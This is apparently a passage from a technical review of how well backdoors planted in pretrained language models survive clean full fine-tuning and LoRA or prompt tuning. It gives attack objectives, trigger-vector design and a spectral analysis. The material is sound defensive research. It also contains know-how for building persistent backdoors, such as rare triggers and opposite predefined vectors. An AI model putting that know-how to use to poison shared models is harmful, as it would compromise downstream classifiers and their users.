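| User's dataset | Proxy | Full, proxy | LoRA, proxy | Full, same data | LoRA, same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDB | 43.4% | 89.8% | 65.6% | 99.2% |
| CR | MR | 65.5% | 96.0% | 77.7% | 99.4% |
| CoLA | SST-2 | 79.2% | 80.7% | 96.1% | 99.8% |

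The same-data attacker did better on every dataset, and the difference was largest under full fine-tuning. For LLaMA with the sentence trigger on SST-2, full fine-tuning left an ASR of 99.67% when the attacker had used SST-2 and 14.19% when the attacker had used IMDB. The one clear reversal was for BERT with the rare string, where the ASR was 45.80% with the same data and 77.63% with the proxy.

A likely explanation is the size of the training updates. With the usual classification loss, an example's update is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. If the attacker has already trained the base on the same reviews, p is close to 1 for most of them, so the user's training hardly changes the weights, even when all of them are trainable. If the attacker used proxy data instead, the user's training has more to correct, and those corrections disturb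 the backdoor. Zhao and colleagues also conclude that tuning overwrites less of the poison when the data do not shift.

CoLA is the only dataset on which full fine-tuning offered almost no advantage in the proxy setting, and it is also the hardest to interpret. The attacker's target was label 0, which in CoLA's standard coding means "unacceptable". Inserting a meaningless string or an unrelated sentence into a grammatical sentence often makes it unacceptable, so an unpoisoned model might also predict label 0, correctly. The triggers that insert such text had an ASR of at least 98% after full fine-tuning. The syntactic trigger, which rewrites the sentence and may leave it grammatical, had an ASR of only 24% on BERT and 30% on RoBERTa. Without an ASR from clean models, it is unclear how much of the CoLA result comes from the backdoor.

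### Replication with other forms of LoRA

Independent checks of these comparisons are scarce. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) takes its full fine-tuning and LoRA results directly from Zhao and colleagues, so the near-100% ASR it reports after LoRA tuning adds no evidence.

Luong and Chen did poison their own bases, with similar settings, and ran three variants of LoRA on them. PiSSA starts its thin matrices from the largest components of the pretrained matrix, OLoRA starts them from an orthonormal basis that it computes from that matrix, and DoRA trains the direction and the size of the weights separately. For the rare string on SST-2, with IMDB as the proxy, the ASRs were:

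| Base | Full (Zhao) | LoRA (Zhao) | PiSSA | DoRA | OLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 77.63% | 99.70% | 42.57% | 56.11% | 35.09% |
| RoBERTa | 13.75% | 99.74% | 84.82% | 66.23% | 71.84% |
| LLaMA | 33.66% | 100% | 98.68% | 99.67% | 91.97% |

On BERT, all three variants left a lower ASR than full fine-tuning, though they train far fewer parameters. This is the clearest sign that the number of trained parameters alone does not determine how much of a backdoor survives. But the comparison mixes two sets of poisoned bases, and Luong and Chen report the best of several runs for the variants, which favours them. PiSSA also moves part of the poisoned matrix into the trained matrices, so that part is no longer frozen. The variants hardly helped against the sentence trigger, with an ASR on SST-2 between 97.25% and 100% on all three bases.

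The same runs give some idea of the grammar effect on CoLA. With the rare string on BERT, the three variants had ASRs of 57% to 64%, and their clean accuracies were close to that of full fine-tuning. A damaged sentence therefore does not necessarily make every model answer "unacceptable", and part of the near-100% ASR in Zhao and colleagues' tests probably comes from the backdoor.

### What else differed between the methods

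Zhao and colleagues conclude that PEFT is more susceptible because it updates few parameters. Their experiments show that the backdoors survived better under PEFT, but not that the number of updated parameters was the reason, because the methods also differed in other ways.

The order of the PEFT methods only partly fits the explanation. LoRA trains the most parameters of the three methods tested on every base, and in the proxy setting on SST-2 it forgot the most, with an average ASR of 89.8%, against 93.9% for P-tuning v1 and 95.9% for prompt-tuning. In the same-data setting, however, LoRA had the highest ASR (99.2%, against 97.2% and 97.8%).

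**Learning rate.** Zhao and colleagues used rates from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻³, depending on the method, but do not list which method had which rate, even though the learning rate was the only setting that noticeably affected the ASR in their tests. A review, *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), cites evidence that LoRA is more sensitive to the learning rate than full fine-tuning. A LoRA run at the low end of the range might leave intact a backdoor that a higher rate would disturb.

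Zhao and colleagues do not give the number of passes through the training data. Luong and Chen trained BERT and RoBERTa for 20 passes and LLaMA for five, which on SST-2's 6,920 examples means about 4,300 and 1,100 updates, respectively. Comparisons between LLaMA and the two smaller models therefore mix the effects of model size and training length.

The number of different examples may matter more than the number of passes. Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, tuned a poisoned base on 1,000 to 512,000 product reviews. Small datasets left most triggers as effective as before, while large ones weakened them. When they trained for 25 passes on one dataset, the triggers weakened early and then levelled off. Their backdoor was task-agnostic, but *Context is the Key* (2024) reports a similar trend for image models: tuning on more clean data removed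 more of the backdoor, even when that data differed from the attacker's. SST-2 is small by these standards, so full fine-tuning might have weakened the backdoor more on a larger dataset. It is unclear whether the same would have been true of PEFT.

**Distance from the base.** Full fine-tuning may weaken backdoors because it moves the weights further. The results with the same data and with a proxy suggest this, since both cases had the same number of trainable weights and differed only in the need to change them. Zhao and colleagues did not measure how far the weights moved. Distance alone may also be too crude a measure. Li and colleagues observed that clean tuning mainly changes the higher layers, so a backdoor in the lower layers could survive a large change elsewhere.

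**Shared labels.** Before any clean tuning, Luong and Chen's bases poisoned with MR already had an accuracy of 75% to 88% on the user's task, CR. This is possible only if the downloaded model already has a classification layer whose labels mean the same as the user's. The user in such an experiment therefore downloads something close to a finished sentiment classifier and improves it. Someone who downloads a general language model normally attaches a new classification layer and may use other labels, so these experiments probably overstate the danger for users whose tasks the attacker guessed only roughly.

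A LoRA module can evidently learn a good deal without disturbing the backdoor. Luong and Chen's LLaMA bases poisoned with IMDB performed at chance on SST-2, with 50% to 51% accuracy. Starting from a base prepared in a similar way, Zhao and colleagues' LoRA tuning reached 95.94% clean accuracy and left the ASR at 100%. The LLaMA results do not fit Luong and Chen's argument that LoRA makes only small adjustments because the base already performs well.

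Tuning on a task unlike the attacker's does not always weaken a backdoor. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes a backdoor that makes a tuned model reveal its tuning data in response to a special instruction. Clean tuning for one to ten passes did not weaken it. According to the paper, the special instruction differs so much from the user's instructions that training on the user's instructions barely affects the response to the special one. The amount of recovered data rose with the number of passes, but this does not show that the backdoor grew stronger, because a model also memorises more of its data as training continues.

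This result and the finding that proxies make backdoors easier to forget can both hold, because they compare the user's data with different things. When the user's data differ from the attacker's clean data, the weights have to change more. When the user's data differ from the triggered inputs, those changes are less likely to affect the model's response to the trigger. An attacker would want a base that already fits the user's task well and a trigger unlike anything in the user's data.

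### How much LoRA forgets in general

Studies of forgetting without backdoors have controlled some of these factors better. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on code and on mathematics, using either up to 20 billion tokens of raw text or question-and-answer pairs (instruction tuning). They chose the learning rate for each method by an extensive search. They measured forgetting by the model's average accuracy on three tests of common sense and school science, which were unrelated to the new material.

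| Training | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 0.545 | 0.617 (rank 256) |
| Code, instruction tuning | 0.414 | 0.509 (rank 64) |
| Mathematics, raw text | 0.613 | 0.616 (rank 256) |
| Mathematics, instruction tuning | 0.559 | 0.567 (rank 256) |

LoRA forgot clearly less than full fine-tuning when trained on code, but at rank 256 it forgot almost as much when trained on mathematics. Lower ranks forgot less but also learned less. After four passes of instruction tuning on code, the rank-16 model solved 35.8% of the programming problems in a standard test, and the rank-256 model solved 49.8%, about the same as full fine-tuning at its best.

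Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, extended this to RoBERTa-base, the smaller version of the model that Zhao and colleagues used. They tuned it on six classification tasks until LoRA and full fine-tuning had equivalent accuracy, then measured how well it still predicted its original training text. LoRA forgot less on every task. This supports the view that the kind of difference Zhao and colleagues saw between the methods is real and does not depend on LoRA learning the task badly.

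It does not hold at every setting. When Shuttleworth and colleagues raised the learning rate for a rank-8 module on one of the tasks, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning, while its accuracy on the new task showed no matching change. They trace the forgetting to intruder dimensions. A singular value decomposition breaks a weight matrix into directions, each with a strength. An intruder dimension is a strong direction in the tuned matrix that resembles none in the original. LoRA created many of them, while full fine-tuning created almost none. In the learning-rate experiment, the number of intruder dimensions and the amount of forgetting rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.971.

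Shuttleworth and colleagues also tested whether the intruder dimensions cause the forgetting. In a RoBERTa model tuned to detect duplicate questions, they reduced the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix to 70% of its strength. Forgetting fell by 33.2%, and accuracy on that task did not change. When they weakened original directions of similar strength instead, forgetting increased.

These studies planted no backdoors, and a backdoor may not behave like general ability. Common sense draws on patterns throughout the training text, while a backdoor is a single narrow link that the user's data almost never activate. The studies do offer a better design for backdoor tests. Biderman and colleagues plot learning against forgetting for many training lengths and ranks, so readers can compare two methods at the same level of learning. A plot of ASR against clean accuracy, with several learning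 rates for each method, would show whether LoRA generally keeps more of a backdoor or did so only at the settings Zhao and colleagues chose.

LoRA also caused more forgetting when tuning was repeated. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging the LoRA module into the weights after each task and starting a new one. Performance on earlier tasks fell faster than under full fine-tuning at every rank, and fastest at low ranks, because each task added its own intruder dimensions. Public models often go through several rounds of tuning and merging by different people, whereas Zhao and colleagues tuned each poisoned base only once. A backdoor that keeps its full strength after one round of LoRA tuning may not survive six rounds of tuning and merging.

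## Clean tuning of a base whose backdoor targets no particular task

The backdoors that Zhao and colleagues planted relied on a guess about the user's task. Someone who uploads a base model to a public repository often has little basis for that guess, because the same model may end up in spam filters, review classifiers and news sorters. With a task-agnostic backdoor, the attacker avoids guessing by tying the trigger to the vector that the base outputs, before any task or label exists. Each user's own training then attaches a label to that vector.

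These backdoors also allow a cleaner comparison between PEFT and full fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues' results may depend on a classification layer inherited from the attacker, whereas here the user trains a new one under either method.

### Two losses on the base

BERT and RoBERTa add a special token at the start of every input. A classifier usually reads only the final vector at that position, which serves as a summary of the whole text. Most task-agnostic attacks aim at an output vector of this kind. Wei, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *LMSanitator*, write their common objective as

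θ* = arg min over θ of λₑ E[Lₑ(f(x ⊕ τ; θ), v)] + λᵤ E[Lᵤ(f(x; θ))]

Here θ is the full set of the base's weights, f(x; θ) is the output vector for the text x, and E averages over ordinary sentences. The attacker fixes the predefined vector v before training. This is the usual two-part backdoor loss, except that the first part measures how far the outputs for triggered inputs are from v. Neither part contains a task label, so the attacker needs only plain text.

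If the training succeeds, f(x ⊕ τ) is close to v for every x, so a glowing review and a scathing one produce almost the same output once they contain the trigger. The attack also takes little compute. Wei and colleagues poisoned RoBERTa-base in under 25 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

For triggered inputs, POR, from *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, and NeuBA, from *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (2021), both minimise the mean squared difference between the summary vector and v. They differ in how they preserve the model's behaviour on clean inputs. POR keeps an unpoisoned copy of the model and penalises any difference between the two models' outputs. NeuBA continues the base's original training task, masked-word prediction, in which the model fills in words that the training procedure has hidden.

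Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, designed BToP for classifiers that phrase the task as a sentence with a gap, such as "It was a ___ movie", and read the model's prediction for the missing word. BToP therefore targets a different position, pulling the vector at the gap towards v. Like NeuBA, it uses masked-word prediction to preserve clean behaviour.

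The remaining two attacks have no predefined vector. BadPre trains the model to predict a random word instead of the correct masked word when the trigger is present, and damage to the summary vector is a side effect. UOR uses contrastive learning, which pulls the vectors of one group of inputs together and pushes different groups apart. Kim and colleagues say UOR aims to move triggered inputs away from the region of their correct labels. According to *Patronus* (2025), a study of backdoors that carry over from base models, learning the vectors this way gives UOR better coverage of tasks and makes it harder to notice than choosing them by hand.

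| Attack | Output it attacks | What triggered inputs train towards | Fixed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| POR | Summary vector | Predefined vector | Yes |
| NeuBA | Summary vector | Predefined vector | Yes |
| BToP | Vector at the gap | Predefined vector | Yes |
| BadPre | Word predictions | Random words | No |
| UOR | Output vector | A region away from the correct label, found in training | No |

An attacker who uses a predefined vector still has to guess which position the user will read. Wei and colleagues matched each attack to the position read by the tuning method, which real attackers may not always manage to do. They tested BToP against P-tuning, which reads the masked position, and POR and NeuBA against P-tuning v2, which reads the summary vector.

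### An example in two dimensions

Suppose the base outputs vectors with only two entries, z₁ and z₂. One user sorts film reviews, and the base places positive reviews around (2, 1) and negative ones around (0, −1). The user trains a linear head, which is a classification layer that takes a weighted sum of the entries and compares it with a threshold. If the two groups are equally large and equally spread out, the natural boundary runs halfway between their centres, and the head predicts "positive" when

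z₁ + z₂ − 1 > 0

A second user builds a spam filter on the same base, which places spam around (−1, 1) and legitimate mail around (1, 0). That head predicts "spam" when

−2z₁ + z₂ − 0.5 > 0

Before either user trained anything, the attacker planted four triggers with four different vectors:

| Predefined vector | Film score | Film label | Spam score | Spam label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | Positive | −1.5 | Legitimate |
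| (−1, −1) | −3 | Negative | 0.5 | Spam |
| (1, −1) | −1 | Negative | −3.5 | Legitimate |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | Negative | 2.5 | Spam |

The first trigger makes every review positive and every email legitimate. The attacker could not have chosen those labels, because they depend on where the base places each user's classes and on what the users call them, but the attacker can find them out afterwards. Wei and colleagues describe a spammer who sends messages with different triggers to a finished filter, sees which trigger gets through and uses it from then on.

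An attacker who planted only the trigger for (1, −1) could force the film classifier to output "negative" but never "positive". Planting several triggers with different vectors makes it more likely that at least one produces the label the attacker wants. Opposite vectors are especially useful when there are two classes. If the head computes w·z + b, the scores for v and −v are w·v + b and −w·v + b, which have opposite signs whenever |w·v| is larger than |b|. In the film example, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) get different labels. The pair (1, −1) and (−1, 1) fails because w·v is zero for both, so b alone decides the label and both come out negative.

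Real attacks use the same idea in more dimensions. Xu and colleagues built six vectors for RoBERTa-large by repeating patterns of two 1s and two −1s, such as (1, 1, −1, −1), until they filled all 1,024 entries. They form three opposite pairs, and vectors from different pairs are at right angles. For POR, *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* proposes two schemes. The first moves in steps from a vector of only −1s to a vector of only 1s, so that the vectors don't all lie near the classification boundary. The second assumes the labels' regions are spread evenly over the output space and distributes the vectors accordingly.

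Wei et al. and Kim et al. both used the second scheme and call their six vectors orthogonal. Wei et al. split each vector into four equal parts filled with 1s and −1s. If each part holds a single value, at most four such vectors can be mutually orthogonal. This doesn't weaken the attack, because the other two may be opposites of vectors in the set. Attackers may even have more vectors than they planted, because when Wei et al. inserted two triggers into one text, the output resembled a mixture of the two vectors.

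### What a success rate says about the label

Papers on task-agnostic backdoors usually insert each of several triggers in turn and count a success if any of them produces a wrong answer. A trigger that always yields the same vector always yields the same label, whatever kind of head the user trains, because a head gives identical inputs identical answers. With C classes of equal size, the trigger therefore causes an error on every input outside one class, a share of 1 − 1/C. This is 50% with two classes, 75% with four and 80% with five.

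The ASR reaches 100% if the six triggers cover as few as two labels, because every input then has at least one trigger that leads to a wrong label. The ASR is therefore the same whether the triggers reach two of four labels or all four, and it can be 100% even when an attacker cannot get the specific label they want. As a rough model, if each trigger lands on one of four labels at random, six triggers cover at least two labels 99.9% of the time, but they include a given label only 82% of the time and cover all four only 38% of the time.

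By the same reasoning, an ASR well below 50% on a balanced two-class dataset means that the triggers no longer force a label, so tuning must have changed how the model responds to them. An ASR near 50% suggests that the triggers still work but all produce the same label.

### When the vector moves

If the user freezes the base and trains only a linear head, the base still maps triggered inputs to the predefined vector. More clean data may move the decision boundary and change the label that the trigger forces, but no amount of it lets the head recover the content of the review, because the vector no longer contains it. To recover that content, the user would have to change the representation.

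Full fine-tuning does this, even though the clean data contain no triggers. Take one layer that computes Wh, and let h_τ be the vector that enters it when the trigger is present, so that v = Wh_τ. Tuning changes W to W + ΔW and moves the output by ΔWh_τ. Under plain gradient descent, ΔW is a sum of terms that each contain the vector hᵢ of one clean training example, so the shift has the form

ΔWh_τ = Σ cᵢ (hᵢ·h_τ)

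where cᵢ depends on the error on example i. The predefined vector moves only to the extent that the trigger's activations overlap with those of ordinary text. This fits the finding in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* that rare triggers help to prevent fine-tuning from erasing NeuBA. A rare string may activate directions that clean text barely uses.

LoRA adds BAh_τ at this layer, and a prompt or prefix changes the vectors that attention combines. A module can therefore also shift v, although the frozen weights still produce it.

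Tuning can move a trigger's vector without removing the backdoor. Suppose it shifts the vector for the film classifier's first trigger from (1, 1) to (0.4, 0.4). The score falls to −0.2, so the classifier now labels every review containing the trigger negative. The backdoor still works, but with a different target. It stops working only when the vectors of triggered inputs differ from one another again.

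In a simple model, the output is a blend, (1 − m)v + mz, of the predefined vector v and the text's normal vector z, where m is the fraction of the normal output that tuning has recovered. For v = (1, 1) and a negative review at (0, −1), the film score is 1 − 3m, so the head classifies the review correctly once m exceeds 1/3. For v = (−1, −1) and a positive review at (2, 1), the score is 5m − 3, so m has to reach 3/5. Triggers whose vectors lie far from the boundary therefore survive more tuning, which partly explains why several triggers planted in the same model can fade at different rates.

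### ASR against the amount of clean data

Wei and colleagues planted POR in RoBERTa-base and tuned the poisoned model on AG's News with training sets of different sizes. Under full fine-tuning, the ASR fell gradually as the training set grew, but under prompt-tuning it stayed high at every size. Both methods used the same poisoned base, attack and task, so this is closer to a controlled comparison than most of the evidence in situation B.

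They also used t-SNE, which compresses high-dimensional vectors into two dimensions, to plot the output vectors of the two tuned models after training on 6,000 examples. The triggered outputs of the prompt-tuned model lay close to the predefined vector v, and those of the fully tuned model lay far from it. t-SNE preserves which points are neighbours much better than it preserves distances, so the first finding is more reliable than the second. Even if the fully tuned model's triggered outputs are far from v, they could be nearly the same for every text, in which case the trigger would force some other label.

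Kim and colleagues saw the same contrast in their own RoBERTa models with POR. The output for a triggered input stayed similar to the predefined vector under PEFT but changed greatly under full fine-tuning. In their adapter models, this similarity was strongest in the upper layers.

It is unclear how much data full fine-tuning needs to weaken the backdoor. Wei and colleagues cite *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* for the finding that POR's triggers weaken sharply beyond about 32,000 training examples. In Wei and colleagues' own plot, the fully tuned outputs are already far from the vector with less than a fifth as many. Both results can be right, because the two studies used different tasks and a shift in the vector need not lower the ASR at once. But 32,000 is not a general threshold. Many users tune with fewer examples than that, and full fine-tuning may then leave much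 of the backdoor in place.

Wei and colleagues ran this test on one attack, one base model and one dataset. They also treat prompt-tuning as "immune to catastrophic forgetting". This is true of the frozen weights, but their other results show that it is not always true of the tuned model's behaviour.

### Very small datasets

Xu and colleagues tested tuning on very little data. They planted BToP in RoBERTa-large and then tuned the whole model, so their experiments are not PEFT. They used 16 examples per class, or 64 for fake-review and fake-news detection, and trained for ten epochs. ASR averaged 99.5% over six datasets and was lowest on IMDB, at 98.1%. The average changed little with up to 128 examples per class, which is only 512 examples for a four-class task.

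Their ASR counts a success if any of six triggers changes a correct prediction, but ordinary damage to the text explains little of the ASR. In models built on a clean base, inserting a string of three random words, with three tries per text, changed 4.0% to 21.0% of correct predictions. The backdoor accounts for most of the gap between these figures and the ASR, although six tries would raise the random-word figures somewhat.

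Tuning a model to fill a gap also seems to disturb its outputs less than tuning it with a new classification layer. Xu and colleagues searched clean base models for short phrases that disrupt word prediction. The best set of phrases changed an average of 49.9% of correct predictions in gap-filling classifiers. When they repeated the search for classifiers with an ordinary classification layer, the phrases they found worked barely better than random words. They attribute this to a large shift in the summary vector during fine-tuning. The test involved no backdoor, but it suggests that how a user frames the task affects how far full fine-tuning moves the base's outputs.

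The attacker can also predict the label a little better when the classifier works by filling a gap with a word. The layer that turns the vector at the gap into a word is already part of the base, so the attacker can calculate which words each predefined vector makes most likely. If the user picks obvious words for the labels, such as "good" and "bad", the attacker can then guess the label, though later tuning may change it.

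### Two kinds of prompt

Wei and colleagues then measured the three predefined-vector attacks under prompt-tuning on six text-classification datasets, with base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa. Each attack has 24 results, averaged over three runs:

| Attack | Tuning method | Mean ASR | Results above 99% | Lowest ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BToP | P-tuning | 97.6% | 20 of 24 | 76.33% |
| POR | P-tuning v2 | 81.7% | 10 of 24 | 18.76% |
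| NeuBA | P-tuning v2 | 72.0% | 9 of 24 | 11.11% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that P-tuning is more vulnerable than P-tuning v2 because P-tuning v2 trains more parameters and so depends less on the base. This explanation is plausible and matches what Zhao and colleagues found on RoBERTa with task-specific backdoors. But the comparison cannot confirm it, because each tuning method faced different attacks and BToP may be a stronger one.

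NeuBA had an ASR of only 11.11% on RTE with BERT-large. On the Enron spam dataset with RoBERTa-large, NeuBA had 13.10% and POR had 26.63%. Both datasets have two classes of equal size, so triggers that still forced a label would have scored about 50%. The prompts must have changed the triggered outputs enough for most texts to keep their correct labels, even though the base was frozen. Wei and colleagues found that the ASR was very low when triggered and clean outputs were about equally similar to the predefined vector.

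Other low figures may reflect which label the triggers happened to force. With POR on AG's News, BERT-large had an ASR of 74.00%, close to the 75% expected if every trigger forces the same topic. On a text-message dataset with far more legitimate messages than spam, the same attack and model had an ASR of 21.62% overall but 52.40% when averaged over the two classes. Triggers that mostly force "legitimate" would produce this pattern, because most messages already have that label, and they would still let spam through despite the low ASR.

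Users would seldom notice these backdoors from their test scores, because clean accuracy usually differed by less than one percentage point between models built on clean and poisoned bases. Larger differences occurred mainly on tasks with more classes or less data. With BToP and P-tuning on RoBERTa-large, accuracy on five-class Yelp review classification fell from 60.84% to 49.88%, and NeuBA reduced RoBERTa-base's accuracy on RTE from 76.90% to 70.15%.

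### Adapters, LoRA and prefixes

Kim and colleagues extended the evidence to the three other main kinds of module. They tuned poisoned RoBERTa-base models on 6,000 clean examples from each of three datasets: SST-2, AG's News and HSOL, which contains social-media posts labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The models in the table below had no defence. For each dataset, the first figure is the ASR when an attack counts as successful if any of six triggers works. The second is an average over the six triggers of the share of inputs from other classes that receive the label the trigger forces most often.

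| Attack | Module | SST-2, any / average | AG's News, any / average | HSOL, any / average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POR | Adapter | 100% / 99.94% | 100% / 99.83% | 100% / 91.12% |
| POR | LoRA | 100% / 95.06% | 100% / 99.26% | 100% / 97.28% |
| POR | Prefix | 100% / 98.94% | 100% / 93.43% | 100% / 94.42% |
| NeuBA | Adapter | 100% / 83.51% | 98.32% / 83.68% | 98.55% / 84.62% |
| NeuBA | LoRA | 100% / 96.95% | 98.54% / 65.76% | 99.95% / 74.97% |
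| NeuBA | Prefix | 99.88% / 95.99% | 99.95% / 87.70% | 99.78% / 79.86% |
| BadPre | Adapter | 51.22% / 94.88% | 76.73% / 96.33% | 98.37% / 92.27% |
| BadPre | LoRA | 50.87% / 94.77% | 76.78% / 96.44% | 62.62% / 33.12% |
| BadPre | Prefix | 51.32% / 94.50% | 77.24% / 96.09% | 19.38% / 73.89% |

The backdoors survived all three kinds of module. Slow learning cannot explain this, because the LoRA modules had rank 16 and trained for 30 passes at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴. That rate is 25 times the one Zhao and colleagues used when they poisoned LoRA's tuning data. With POR, LoRA reached a clean accuracy of 93.30% on SST-2, but the triggers still had an average ASR of 95.06%.

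The number of trained parameters made no consistent difference either. The adapters trained 1.44% of the model's parameters, about three times as many as LoRA (0.47%) or prefix-tuning (0.44%). Averaged over the three datasets, POR's second figure was 97.0% for adapters, 97.2% for LoRA and 95.6% for prefixes. For NeuBA, adapters fell between the other two. All three modules may be too small for these differences in size to matter. Kim and colleagues do not report the ASR after full fine-tuning, so their table shows that the backdoors persist under PEFT but not how much more than under full fine-tuning.

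BadPre's results follow the pattern expected when all the triggers force one label. Its first figure is close to 50% on the two-class SST-2 and close to 75% on the four-class AG's News, while the average trigger sends about 95% of the other inputs to a single label. This makes sense because BadPre has no separate vector for each trigger. It trains the model to predict random words whenever any of the six triggers appears, so they probably lead to similar outputs. The attack can therefore severely damage a classifier while giving the attacker little choice of label. The low figure for prefixes on HSOL probably has the same cause as the text-message result, because most posts in that dataset belong to one class.

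Attack success also varies with the base model. On BERT with prefix-tuning, NeuBA's any-of-six ASR on SST-2 was only 42.26%, and its average ASR per trigger was 16.77%. NeuBA also sometimes fails against P-tuning v2, which works much like prefix-tuning. The failures do not follow model size in any simple way. On RoBERTa-large, POR's average ASR per trigger on SST-2 was 72.20% under LoRA and 99.35% under prefix-tuning.

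### Comparing these figures with other papers

The any-of-six ASR is not comparable with the figures from Zhao and colleagues, who fixed one trigger and one label in advance. For NeuBA with LoRA on AG's News, the any-of-six ASR is 98.54%, about 33 points above the single-trigger average of 65.76%. The average is fairer to compare, but it also favours the attacker, because Kim and colleagues pick each trigger's best label after seeing the results.

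The difference can also be reversed: BadPre's any-of-six ASR on SST-2 is more than 40 points lower than its average. The any-of-six measure indicates whether an attacker with six triggers can make the model misclassify a given text. The per-trigger measures are more useful for deciding whether tuning has weakened a backdoor, because they show how firmly a trigger controls the output.

The dataset-size experiment uses the same measure for full fine-tuning and prompt-tuning, so its comparison of the two is less exposed to this problem. The measure could still hide a partial loss. If tuning disabled four of the six triggers and the other two forced different labels, the ASR would remain at 100%. A falling curve under full fine-tuning therefore indicates that most of the triggers have weakened, but a flat curve under prompt-tuning doesn't rule out the loss of several.

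### Small encoders, rare strings and fixed answers

Wei and colleagues tuned only BERT and RoBERTa, as did Kim and colleagues. Both models are encoders, which read a whole text and output vectors, and they are much smaller than the language models that people most often adapt with LoRA today. Even among encoders, the attacks do not transfer automatically. Wei and colleagues could not get NeuBA's training to converge on three other models, and BToP does not apply directly to XLNet, which doesn't use masked-word prediction in the same way as BERT and RoBERTa.

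Both groups used the same six short letter strings as triggers. A common word, a sentence or a writing style is more similar to users' data, and its effect as a trigger might fade faster under either tuning method.

Most of the evidence comes from tasks that assign one label to a text. Kim and colleagues also changed POR and NeuBA to attack every token's vector, and tested them on tasks with longer answers. In a task that marks names in text, inserting POR's triggers lowered a LoRA model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 85.60 points from 91.31. In question answering, where the model selects a passage as the answer, F1 fell by 58.83 points from 84.91. These drops show that the attacks ruin the answers, but not that an attacker can choose what replaces them.

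This kind of backdoor would be harder still to use against text generation. A model such as LLaMA has no summary token and no gap to fill, and it computes a new output vector for every word it writes. Forcing all these vectors to one fixed value would make the model repeat the same word, which a user would notice at once. An attacker could instead target the last token's vector, which classifiers built on such models usually take as input. Neither study tested this, so the strongest evidence that a frozen base preserves task-agnostic backdoors applies to small text classifiers.

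## A spectral explanation of why LoRA leaves a backdoor in place

A LoRA module cannot overwrite a backdoor in the frozen weights, but it adds its own output to theirs and could in principle suppress the backdoor. In most tests on poisoned base models, it did not. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen argue that this is mainly because LoRA's update is weak compared with the pretrained weights and points in unhelpful directions. They think this matters more than LoRA's low rank, which is usually said to let it change too little of the model. The kernel theory of Liang and colleagues addresses a different problem, how readily a module learns a new trigger from poisoned data.

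### Rank and strength

A singular value decomposition writes a weight matrix as a sum:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The unit vectors v₁, v₂, … are input directions at right angles to each other, and the unit vectors u₁, u₂, … are the matching output directions. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the factors by which the matrix scales each input direction, so it maps v₁ to σ₁u₁. The largest singular value, also called the spectral norm, is the largest factor by which the matrix can scale the length of any input.

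The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. A rank-8 LoRA update has at most eight, but the low-rank form does not limit their size. A rank-1 update can therefore be far stronger than a full-rank one in the direction it acts on.

### Cancelling a trigger or outweighing it

Luong and Chen picture the tuned matrix as a sum of a clean part, a poisoned part and the update:

W′ = W_clean + W_pois + sΔW

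Here ΔW = BA is the LoRA update and s = α/r is its scaling factor. The update can disable a trigger either by cancelling the poisoned part or by strengthening the evidence for the correct label until that evidence outweighs the trigger.

Suppose a positive film review contains a trigger for "negative", and let the margin be the score for "positive" minus the score for "negative". The trigger contributes −10 and the rest of the review +2, so the margin is −8 and the model answers "negative". An update could cancel the trigger by adding 10 only when the trigger is present, or outweigh it by adding, say, 9 to every positive review. The second update brings the triggered review to +1 and the same review without the trigger to +11.

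Clean data contain no triggers, so training on them can produce only the second response, and ordinary training does little to push it that far. With two classes, a margin of 5 already gives the correct label a probability of 99.3%, so training makes only tiny corrections, which plausibly explains why the update stays weak. Luong and Chen analyse only the second mechanism, which they call task dominance.

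### Deriving the threshold

Their model is a single linear classifier with frozen weights W₀ and inputs of length 1. Let x be a clean input, x̃ the same input with the trigger, and c a vector with 1 at the correct label, −1 at the attacker's target and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the class scores by c gives the margin, so for the triggered input

M(s) = c·W₀x̃ + s (c·ΔWx̃)

This is a straight line in s. The first term is negative because the backdoor works. If the update pushes the triggered input towards the correct label, the second term grows with s and eventually outweighs the first.

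To find out when, write σ_pre for the largest singular value of W₀ and σ_Δ for that of ΔW. Three coefficients between 0 and 1 describe how well each matrix uses its strength:

- ρ_bd is the base's push towards the attacker's target, as a share of the strongest push that W₀ could give.
- ρ_cl is a lower limit on the update's push towards the correct label on the clean input, as a share of what ΔW could give.
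- ρ_tr is an upper limit on how much adding the trigger changes the update's push, measured on the same scale.

The update's push on the triggered input is its push on the clean input plus the change that the trigger causes. At worst, that change works entirely against the correct label. The update therefore contributes at least s(ρ_cl − ρ_tr)‖c‖σ_Δ, while the base contributes −ρ_bd‖c‖σ_pre. With ρ_eff = ρ_cl − ρ_tr, clean alignment minus trigger alignment, the margin is at least

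‖c‖ (s ρ_eff σ_Δ − ρ_bd σ_pre)

and this is positive whenever s exceeds

s* = (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) × (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

The formula requires ρ_eff to be positive. If the update responds to the trigger as strongly as to the task, no scale is guaranteed to help, and a larger scale may strengthen the backdoor.

Two invented cases show how widely the threshold can vary:

| ρ_bd | ρ_eff | σ_pre / σ_Δ | s* |
|---|---|---|---|
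| 0.5 | 0.2 | 20 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

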